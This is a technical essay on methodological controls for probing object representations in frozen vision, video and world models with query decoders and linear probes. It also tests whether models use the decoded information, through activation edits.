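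*When Do Cheap Probes Predict Expensive Training?* (2026) illustrates why a sweep should cover the type of readout as well as its size. The study applied 13 readouts to models of three-dimensional medical scans. All 13 led to the same conclusion for size, density, texture and disease, but location required a readout that supplied spatial information.

The paper treats that readout as the strongest all-round probe, which is reasonable for predicting how useful a model will be. But when a query decoder is meant to measure what the activations contain, getting location from position codes is a problem. Retraining the decoder without position codes fixes this. Its attention then has no built-in order, so shuffling the positions leaves its output unchanged, and any information about where a particular object is must come from the activations.

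This control doesn't show that the model has located any objects, because a vision transformer usually adds its own position codes to the patches at the input, and an untrained copy does the same. The decoder's learned queries can also still encode typical object locations, which the constant-list baseline measures. Raw patches contain no record of their place in the image, so the raw-patch decoder should keep its position codes.

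If a small decoder succeeds, the objects are easy to read from the activations, but they may still be present in another form when it fails, as with the scrambled activations.

### Why 5 per cent of the parameters can be enough

Some researchers skip the sweep because their probe is much smaller than the model. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) used an attention probe of about 15.9 million parameters to compare frozen video encoders of about 300 million. They argue that the probe, at about 5 per cent of the encoder's size, can reveal structure in the activations without adding much of its own.

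The probe's size as a percentage of the model's doesn't measure what the probe can compute. The same probe would be about 0.5 per cent of the size of a model with 3 billion parameters and three times the size of LeWorldModel's encoder, but it could learn the same functions in each case.

In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a probe with roughly 1 per cent as many weights as the model, ELMo, still learned random labels with 92.8 per cent accuracy. The probe had 1,000 hidden units and read vectors of 1,024 numbers, so it had about 1.1 million weights, compared with ELMo's 94 million or so.

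The probe in the video study has 15.9 million parameters, which is a lot for finding objects. DETR's entire transformer, encoder and decoder together, has 17.8 million. The Slot Attention model that Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained on CLEVR has only 0.9 million, and it learned from pixels to separate simple objects. The video probe has two layers and was not built to list objects, so it may not do this well, but its size is no reason to think it couldn't.

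Alrasheed and colleagues make a stronger argument by using the same probe design for every encoder. On a dataset with 174 kinds of action, the probe reached 71.8 per cent with V-JEPA 2.1, 51.8 with VideoMAEv2 and 29.9 with VideoPrism. The differences therefore depend on the encoders. They show that the probe can't make up for everything an encoder lacks, but not how much of the 71.8 per cent the probe contributed.

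They also argue that because the encoders were frozen, they must have learned the direction of time before probing. But freezing only guarantees that the encoders didn't change. If separate tokens record what happened early and late in the video, the probe can learn to compare them. Sträter and Doughty (2026), in *Where Do We (Not) Need Temporal Context in Low-Resource Video Task Adaptation?*, describe setups in which a probe attends over tokens from video segments that the model processed separately, so any comparison between segments has to happen in the probe. But they found that tasks about motion needed temporal processing mainly in the model.

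Linear probes also support the direction claim. Alrasheed and colleagues used them on averaged vectors to distinguish opposite actions with the same object, such as opening and closing a fridge. Accuracy was 63 to 68 per cent on three V-JEPA models, 57 on VideoMAEv2 and 61 on VideoPrism, where chance is 50. The advantage is modest, but a linear probe on an average can't compare frames, so this result is better evidence about the encoders than their small probe-to-encoder ratio.

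### True outlines and unfamiliar scenes

The mask-pooled upper bound, a probe that is given the true outlines, distinguishes failures to find an object from failures to read its attributes. If this probe reads colours well but the query decoder doesn't, the decoder probably failed to find or separate the objects. If both do badly, the colour may be missing, stored outside the outline or too hard for the output head to read.

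This control is more informative when the researcher also applies it to raw patches. Suppose the decoder is nearly perfect on both inputs when given the outlines, but without them does far better on activations than on patches. The attributes are then easy to recognise in both inputs, so the advantage probably comes from grouping. As in Michalkiewicz and colleagues' foveated study, the bound can't show whether the model did the grouping itself.

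A researcher can test the decoder on unfamiliar scenes to check whether it has memorised its training lists. These scenes could include new combinations of colour and shape, and could also contain more objects than the training scenes, such as five or six instead of two to four. If the decoder does well on them, it is unlikely to be relying on memorised lists.

Tests on new scenes with extra objects don't show that the model did the segmentation. A decoder that has learned a general rule for grouping could also pass, as DETR did with an image of 24 giraffes. Failure also has several possible causes. The decoder may lack trained queries for the extra objects, or the unfamiliar images may have changed the model's activations. The raw-patch decoder should be tested on the same scenes for comparison.

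### Objects that the current image doesn't show

Hidden objects are a strong test of memory in a world model. In all the tests so far, a person could list the objects by looking at the picture, but this is impossible when a ball has rolled behind a post. A decoder that receives only the current image has to guess whether the ball is there. If a decoder succeeds when it receives the model's current activations instead, those activations must contain information from earlier frames.

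The test is weaker if the decoder also receives activations from those earlier frames. Suppose a ball moves at constant speed, with its column at $c_2$ in frame 2 and $c_3$ in frame 3, and then disappears behind a post. Its column in frame 5 will be

$$c_5 = c_3 + 2(c_3 - c_2) = 3c_3 - 2c_2$$

One attention head can read $c_3$, another can read $c_2$, and a linear output can combine them. If the ball was at columns 2 and 3, the answer is 5. So a one-layer decoder could predict the hidden ball's column even if the model had encoded each frame separately and never tracked anything.

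Giving the decoder only the latest activations removes this route, but the model may have copied $c_2$ and $c_3$ into them. A researcher can check for this by changing how long the ball stays hidden. If the decoder has learned to add two steps of movement, it will be two steps behind when the ball has been hidden for four steps. If the activations contain the ball's current position, the same decoder should remain correct. This check is a proposal based on the formula.

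#### Two probes, two answers

Xie and Alanwar (2026) ran the most detailed hidden-object test so far in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*. They studied V-JEPA 2, a video model with an encoder and a predictor that fills in missing activations. They rendered pairs of videos of a moving ball, which continued along its path in the first video and vanished in the second. They hid the path from the moment the ball vanished, had the predictor fill it in, and checked whether its output was closer to the encoder's activations for the first video or the second.

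In the largest variant the researchers discuss in detail, the output was closer to the video with the ball in 92 per cent of scenes at the first hidden step, but in none one step later, after 0.27 seconds. When the videos had never contained a ball, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. Hiding much more of the frame extended the same model's memory to 1.1 seconds, so the result depends partly on how the researchers set up the task.

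They also tested a ball inside a closed box. A linear probe on the encoder's activations at the box detected whether the box held a ball, with 91 to 100 per cent accuracy for 3.5 seconds. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames that show the ball entering, so its activations at the box could include information from those frames. The result is evidence that the encoder connects the box with its contents, but not that it carries a memory forward in time.

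The box then opened, and the predictor had to predict what was inside. When Xie and Alanwar applied a probe trained on the encoder's activations, it detected a ball in 2 per cent of scenes after 0.53 seconds and in none after longer delays. But a new probe trained on the predictor's output distinguished these scenes from ones without a ball in the box with 99 to 100 per cent accuracy.

The predictor's output therefore contained a trace of the ball's history, but not in the form the encoder uses for a ball that is present. A query decoder could produce the same contradiction, so researchers need to test it both with and without retraining on hidden objects. A decoder trained on visible objects and applied unchanged to hidden ones can't learn a new rule for extrapolating, but it may miss objects stored in a different form. A decoder retrained on hidden objects can find that form, but it may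 also learn to reconstruct the objects from traces.

#### Controls for hidden objects

Repeating the last view can look like memory. For a stationary hidden ball, Xie and Alanwar's copy of the last visible activations scored 97 to 98 per cent on average, compared with 41 per cent for the predictor. A stationary ball is therefore a poor test of whether a model updates its state. For a moving ball, the copy's score fell from 100 per cent at 0.27 seconds to 58 per cent at 1.07 seconds and 8 per cent at 2.93 seconds, so longer delays are more informative.

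Their test of Cosmos, a model that predicts video piece by piece, shows how one missing control can reverse a conclusion. They scored how strongly the model's predictions favored a ball over an empty space when a moving box opened. The score was 20.1 units higher than for a box in a video that had never shown a ball, which looked like memory. But it was 2.7 units lower than in a video where a ball left the frame just as the box closed, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The predictions seemed to favor a ball being somewhere, but not specifically in the box. For a box that stayed still, the score remained 20.7 units higher.

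Xie and Alanwar used one style of rendered scene and mostly one ball, so their experiments don't show whether a model can keep a list of several hidden objects. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) tests a harder kind of tracking through generated video. It reports that the video generator Seedance 2.5 correctly rotated a turntable by half a turn but then lifted the cup at the original place instead of the one that held the ball. No probe supplied the answer in this test, but a wrong video doesn't show whether the model lost track of the ball or failed to use what it had stored.

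#### Imagined states

A world model can also predict states for which no image exists yet. The researcher encodes a scene, runs the model forward under a series of actions without giving it new images, and decodes the predicted activations, which contain no new image for the decoder to segment.

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *STARWM*, did this with a single object on a changing video background, where actions changed the object's colour, shape and size. They trained probes on the model's state right after it processed an image and again after 15 imagined steps. Their model kept all three attributes almost perfectly, but accuracy for shape collapsed in DreamerV3, the world model they had built it on.

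This design makes it hard for the probe to extrapolate. The right answer depends on 15 actions, so an unchanged copy of the first state isn't enough. A probe could still compute the answer if the state recorded the first shape and all the actions separately. The experiment also doesn't test segmentation, because only one shape is in view. A version for query decoders would need several interchangeable objects, with actions that affect only some of them.

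Failure in an imagined state is harder to interpret than success, because the model may predict the wrong future but still represent separate objects in it. Comparing the decoded list with the correct one can't distinguish this from a failure to represent separate objects, so a researcher would also have to check whether the decoded list is coherent, for example whether it has the right number of objects.

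### An example in which the controls reverse the result

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains query decoders on two frozen models, A and B, and measures the percentage of new scenes for which a decoder's whole list of objects is correct. The full decoder has six layers and trains on 20,000 scenes.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Raw patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full decoder | 96 | 90 | 94 |
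| Random label for each combination | 88 | 82 | 86 |
| Full decoder on an untrained copy | 92 | 91 | – |
| Full decoder, only 500 scenes | 41 | 81 | 38 |
| One layer, position codes for raw patches only | 22 | 74 | 15 |
| Ring of balls, real objects | 92 | 88 | 91 |
| Ring of balls, false objects | 90 | 49 | 89 |
| True outlines supplied | 99 | 93 | 98 |

Judging by the first row, model A seems to represent objects better. Random labels don't change this impression, because selectivity is 8 points in every column. Model B scores slightly below its untrained copy.

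The other rows suggest the opposite. The full decoder does almost as well on raw patches as on model A, and it needs about as many training scenes for each. It also lists false objects in model A nearly as well as real ones. The value of $D$ is (92 − 90) − (91 − 89) = 0, so the decoder could have done all the segmentation on model A by itself.

For model B, $D$ is (88 − 49) − (91 − 89) = 37. A one-layer decoder without position codes lists 74 per cent of model B's scenes correctly, and 500 training scenes are almost enough. Model B has apparently done much of the grouping, while model A's activations are closer to a re-coded picture. Even with true outlines, only 93 per cent of B's lists are correct, so B has probably lost some details of the objects that A and the raw patches preserve, which may explain why it scored lower at first.

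### The controls side by side

| Control | Procedure | What it can rule out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Give each shape and colour combination a fixed random label | An attribute score that depends on memorising | Who found and separated the objects |
| False objects (untested) | Train on halves of two real objects, and repeat on raw patches | A decoder that groups arbitrary parts as easily as real objects | Local blending; differences hidden by scores near 100 per cent |
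| Raw patches | Train and tune the same decoder on pixels | A score that the decoder could reach from the picture | Whether the model contributed recognition or grouping |
| Untrained copy | Randomise the model's weights | An effect of the architecture alone | Damage from random layers, which makes the baseline too weak |
| Every layer | Train the same decoder on each layer | A score that is equally easy to reach at every stage | Whether a fall means lost objects or a changed form |
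| Depth, width and label count | Train a range of decoders on activations and raw patches | A result that needs a large decoder or many labels | Objects stored in a form that small decoders can't read |
| No position codes | Retrain without the decoder's codes | Location supplied by those codes | The model's own input codes; typical places learned by the queries |
| True outlines | Average the vectors inside each object's mask | Poor segmentation as the cause of a low attribute score | Whether the model grouped the patches |
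| New counts and combinations | Test on scenes unlike those in training | Memorised lists | General grouping rules learned by the decoder |
| Hidden objects | Test after an object disappears from view | Reading the answer from the current image | Extrapolation from earlier frames; copying the last view |
| Imagined states | Decode states predicted without new images | Segmenting a new picture | Decoding from stored actions; errors in the prediction itself |

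## Whether the model uses what the decoder reads

A decoder can pass all of these controls and still read information that has no effect on the model's predictions. A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations. The model uses the property if changing its value in the activations changes the model's output to match the new value.

Suppose a small world model only has to predict a ball's next column. It stores the ball's current column in one number, $a$, and its colour in another, $b$, and its last layer outputs $a + 1$. A probe can read the colour perfectly from $b$, but changing $b$ doesn't change the prediction.

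### A direction that reads well and does nothing

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found a similar case in Llama-2-7B, a language model. They gave it a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so that the next digit was the decade of birth, and fitted linear probes for birth year to the activations at the name. To test a probe's direction $v$ (its weights, rescaled to length one), they took a base person and a source person and transplanted only the component along $v$:

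$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + (v\cdot x_{\text{source}} - v\cdot x_{\text{base}})\,v$$

If the model uses that direction, its prediction should move towards the source person's decade. The table gives the mean squared errors for three ways of choosing $v$. Without any transplant, the error in the last column is also 13.7.

| How $v$ was chosen | Error in reading birth year | Error in predicted decade after the transplant |
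|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direct search for effective transplants | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The direction with the lowest reading error had no measurable effect on the prediction. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, shows why. Along each main direction of variation in the activations, the probe's weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

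where $\lambda$ is the penalty and $n$ the number of examples. Ordinary regression has no penalty. A direction with a variance of 0.0001 and a negligible covariance of 0.001 then gets a weight of 10, far more than the 0.5 for a direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. If $\lambda/n$ is 0.1, the weights become 0.01 and 0.45.

Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored the probes on the same 8,000 prompts, so overfitting probably inflates ordinary regression's score in the first column. But overfitting can't explain the results of their second experiment, on a small transformer for which they listed every possible input of up to eight symbols. Ordinary regression again read the target best and again had almost no effect on the output.

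The other two directions show that Llama does use birth year. So a failed edit is evidence that the model doesn't use that direction, but the model may still use the same property in another form.

### Shifting the ball in IRIS

Zhang read positions from IRIS and DIAMOND and also tested whether the models use them. The table compares the R² scores of linear probes and small nonlinear networks on Breakout, at each model's best layer.

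| Property | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle, horizontal | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

On Pong, the linear probes reached 0.97 and 0.98 for the ball, and the nonlinear ones about 0.99 on both models. Zhang concludes that the positions are stored in an approximately linear form, which holds at the best layers but not everywhere. For the ball's horizontal position at one late stage of DIAMOND, a linear probe scored −0.27 and a nonlinear one 0.91, so the linear probe alone would have suggested that this information was gone. In IRIS, the component that turns each frame into tokens already gave 0.83, and the transformer after it added only 0.02.

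Zhang then shifted IRIS's activations at layer 5 along each probe's direction, $h' = h + \alpha\,\hat w$, and measured the change in next-token probabilities as a KL divergence. At the largest reported shift, $\alpha = 40$, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. If the unit is nats, 0.033 is about the divergence when one of two equally likely tokens becomes 63 per cent likely, and 0.002 when it becomes 53 per cent likely.

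Larger shifts produced larger changes, with correlations of about 0.97 for the paddle and both ball coordinates. Almost any direction would give a similar figure, so these correlations are weak evidence for Zhang's conclusion that the model uses the positions. For small shifts, KL divergence generally grows with the square of $\alpha$, and evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ correlate with their own squares at about 0.97. The study reports no shifts along random directions to compare with the probe directions.

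Zhang suggests that IRIS relies more on the paddle than on the ball, since the paddle's effect is about 16 times as large. However, a shift of $\alpha$ moves the probe's reading by $\alpha\lVert w\rVert$, and the length of $w$ differs between probes, so the same $\alpha$ may represent a large move of the paddle and a small move of the ball. The divergence also doesn't show what changed in the prediction. A direct test would check whether the predicted ball moved in the right direction and by the right distance while the paddle and the bricks stayed where they were.

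### Linear probes are not automatically safe

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can succeed on a wide network that has had no training. A network with enough random units computes so many different functions of the image that a weighted sum of them can approximate almost any smooth property. In their simulation with two underlying quantities, an untrained network about 100 units wide already gave a linear R² close to 1. Researchers often treat a linear probe as the safe comparison for a larger decoder because it computes so little, but the three argue that this overlooks what the network itself contributes.

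The benchmark, SVG-World, has scenes with four people and two animals. Its two versions, AquaWorld and WestWorld, use the same layouts but different artwork, and each has 10,000 images. Linear probes had to recover two position coordinates for each of the six figures. For the reverse prediction, the last column gives the share of the input's variance that a linear function of the positions explains.

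| Input to the probe | R² for positions | Variance explained by positions |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 summary token | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Same token, untrained network | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Image reduced to 32 by 32 pixels | 0.995 | 0.17 |

DINOv3 does much better than its untrained copy on both measures, but the small image gives better position readings than DINOv3 and almost the same explained variance. This is probably because each figure moves in its own fixed lane, so a linear probe can learn which pixels to check for each figure. The Breakout ball has no fixed lane, and the linear probe on pixels failed there.

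The transfer test is harder to pass this way. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on one drawing style and tested them on the other. For the average of DINOv3's patch vectors, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the untrained copy, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The gap between the two models stayed at about 0.4. Kutluozen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the directions DINOv3 learned for position are partly independent of drawing style.

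That evidence is weaker for other networks. An untrained CLIP transferred almost as well as the trained one (0.31 against 0.34), and an untrained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, transferred better than the trained one (0.46 against 0.27). Correlation is also unaffected by errors of scale. When Kutluozen and colleagues rescaled the predictions from DINOv3's summary token to fit the new style, R² was only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

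With fixed lanes, the probe also doesn't have to match attributes to objects. In an earlier version of the benchmark, two faces could appear anywhere, and the probe had to list them from left to right. R² stayed below about 0.45 for every attribute, even with the trained network. The low scores may come partly from the sorted list, which creates the responsibility problem, and partly from compressing the image into a single vector. The study didn't test a linear probe at each position.

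A linear probe applied at each position can't group positions into objects, but its results need the same baselines as a query decoder's, and they don't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Kutluozen and colleagues expect edits along a probe's direction to work less well on unfamiliar scenes when the probed property accounts for little of the variance, but they didn't test this.

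### Knowing the target and reaching for it

Robot policies offer a clearer test of use than predicted frames, because the robot either reaches for the right object or doesn't. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. Linear probes accurately recovered the newly named object from the activations, but in simulation the four policies went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials and for the new one in only 0.5 to 13.0 per cent. The instruction still had some influence, since replacing it with a random sentence reduced one policy's success on the original tasks from 98.5 to 52.8 per cent.

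In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied world action models, which predict future video and robot actions together. They trained a linear probe, applied to one image patch position at a time, to decide whether a patch on some object belongs to the object named in the instruction. They paired each scene with at least two instructions, so the correct labels swap while the image stays the same. A probe that detects objects but not the instruction therefore scores exactly 50 per cent.

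One experiment compared a model that mostly ignored instructions with a copy trained further, using scenes in which different instructions required different actions. Averaged over 270 places in the network, the probe's accuracy was 51.5 per cent for the original and 77.5 per cent for the copy. The success rate on new scenes was 11 per cent for the original and 48 per cent for the copy.

To relate decodability to success more closely, Ji and colleagues had the original model and a similarly trained copy attempt each of 36 instructions 20 times. After they accounted for the difference between the models, probe accuracy 10 percentage points higher went with about three times the odds of success, which is the difference between a 20 per cent chance and about a 43 per cent chance. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.03 to 8.6 times the odds. Within each model, the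 correlation between accuracy and success was about 0.3 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

They also intervened directly. For two objects A and B, they took the difference between the objects' patch vectors under the instruction "A" and again under "B". Half the difference between these two results isolates the part that follows the instruction:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(x_A - x_B)_{\text{told A}} - (x_A - x_B)_{\text{told B}}\big]$$

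Adding 32 times this vector to the named object's patches raised success from 3.8 to 53.0 per cent, without any training. Ji and colleagues conclude that the model's later layers respond to the instruction signal, but that a stronger signal for the familiar object normally outweighs it. A factor of 32 is far outside the normal range, and they acknowledge that it may produce activations unlike any in training. The result shows that the signal can direct the robot when amplified, although it has little effect at its usual strength.

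### Editing one object through a query decoder

No published study appears to have edited a model's activations through a set decoder, so the procedure described here is a proposal that extends edits made through simpler probes. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022) describes the basic method, which is to change the activations step by step along the gradient of the probe's loss until the probe predicts the desired value, then run the rest of the model on the edited activations.

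Suppose query $i$ reports the red ball in the three-object scene, and the researcher wants it to report a blue ball in the same place. The decoder's weights stay fixed, and the edited activations $x'$ start as a copy of the originals $x$. Each step changes $x'$ to reduce

$$L = -\log p_i(\text{blue}\mid x') + \mu \sum_{\text{other outputs}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

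The first term rewards "blue" for query $i$. The second, weighted by $\mu$, penalises changes to everything else in the list, including this ball's shape and position and all attributes of the other objects.

The attention formula determines where the edit falls. For one attention head in the first layer, the query's average $o_i$ responds to a change at position $j$ by

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_j} = \alpha_{ij}\Big[W_V + (v_j - o_i)\,u_i^\top\Big]$$

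The factor $\alpha_{ij}$ concentrates the edit on the positions the query attends to most. With scores of 5 on the red ball and 0 elsewhere, this factor is about 148 times as large on the ball as on the background. Colour is therefore a better first test than location, because moving the ball would require large changes at positions the query hardly attends to.

The researcher then runs the model's remaining layers and compares the new prediction with the old one. If the model uses the colour that the decoder read, the predicted frame should show a blue ball where the red one would have been, with the original blue ball and the red cube unchanged. Ideally, the edited prediction should also match the model's prediction for a real image in which that ball is blue.

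Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) ran the closest published test in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, using ordinary probes. One of their environments, Rayworld, contains two moving discs that the model receives only as a line of pixels. They followed a nonlinear probe's gradient for 100 steps to move one disc and leave the other alone, then compared the model's next frame with that of a simulator in which they had moved the same disc.

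The discs' positions were easy to decode, but these edits failed. When Brodjian and colleagues instead trained a separate network to produce activations directly from the desired positions, the model's predictions followed those positions. As with birth year in Llama, the fault was in how the edits used the probe to change the activations. Edits through probes worked better when the targets described how the discs appeared in the line of pixels, which suggests that the model stores something closer to a picture than to a list of coordinates.

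### How an edit can fool the decoder

An edit can change the decoder's list while barely changing the information the model uses. Suppose the decoder computes a ball's column as $a + 10b$, and the model uses only $a$. The smallest edit that raises the reading by one column adds about 0.01 to $a$ and 0.10 to $b$. The decoder's reading moves a full column, but the model's prediction changes as if the ball had moved a hundredth of a column. Emneby and colleagues' unpenalised probe is a real example.

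An edit can also change a query decoder's output by shifting its attention. The second term in the brackets above, $(v_j - o_i)u_i^\top$, describes this effect. If the query already gives the blue ball some weight, the edit can increase that weight until the decoder outputs blue, even though the red ball's vectors still encode red. To prevent this, the researcher can hold the attention weights fixed while computing the edit, but should then run the decoder normally to confirm that the weights have stayed about the same.

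A useful check on an edit is a second decoder that was trained separately and not used to make it. Joseph and colleagues used a separate probe this way in video models to confirm that edited activations indicated the new direction of motion. Agreement between the decoders isn't conclusive, because two decoders trained on the same scenes may both rely on the same activation values, even if the model doesn't use them. Ideally, the second decoder has a different design and reads a later layer, where it can also show whether the edit persisted.

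An edit along the decoder's direction might change the model's prediction only because any disturbance would. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compares shifts along a probe's direction with shifts along a new random vector for each example. For a query decoder, the random edit should have the same size as the original edit and be applied at the same positions. If it disrupts the prediction just as much, the effect is not specific to the decoder's direction.

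Varying what happens after the edit is a stronger check. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) edits a language model's stored state, then swaps the upcoming move to test whether the next state changes accordingly. In a world model, if an edit moves the ball to column 5, the model should predict column 6 after a push right and column 4 after a push left. An edit that only forces a particular output would produce the same prediction after either push.

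The table gives the likely explanations when the researcher changes the red ball to blue.

| Edited decoder | Second decoder | Model's prediction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Red | Red ball | The edit fooled only the first decoder |
| Blue | Blue | Red ball | The model doesn't use this copy of the colour, or later layers restored the original |
| Blue | Blue | Blue ball, other objects unchanged | The model uses the edited colour |
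| Blue | Red or blue | Several objects change | The edit was too large, or the objects share the edited information |

Even the third result doesn't show that the model had grouped the ball's positions, because the edit could have recoloured the four patches of a re-coded picture one by one.

Editing only part of an object could help show whether the model processes each position separately or combines them. A researcher could change the direction of motion at two of the ball's four positions. A model that processes the positions separately should predict that the ball tears in half, while one that combines them should predict that the whole ball changes direction or stays on its course. Blending between neighbouring patches could also hold the ball together, so the test needs a comparison with two touching balls, where the two edited positions belong to one ball and the two unedited positions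 to the other.
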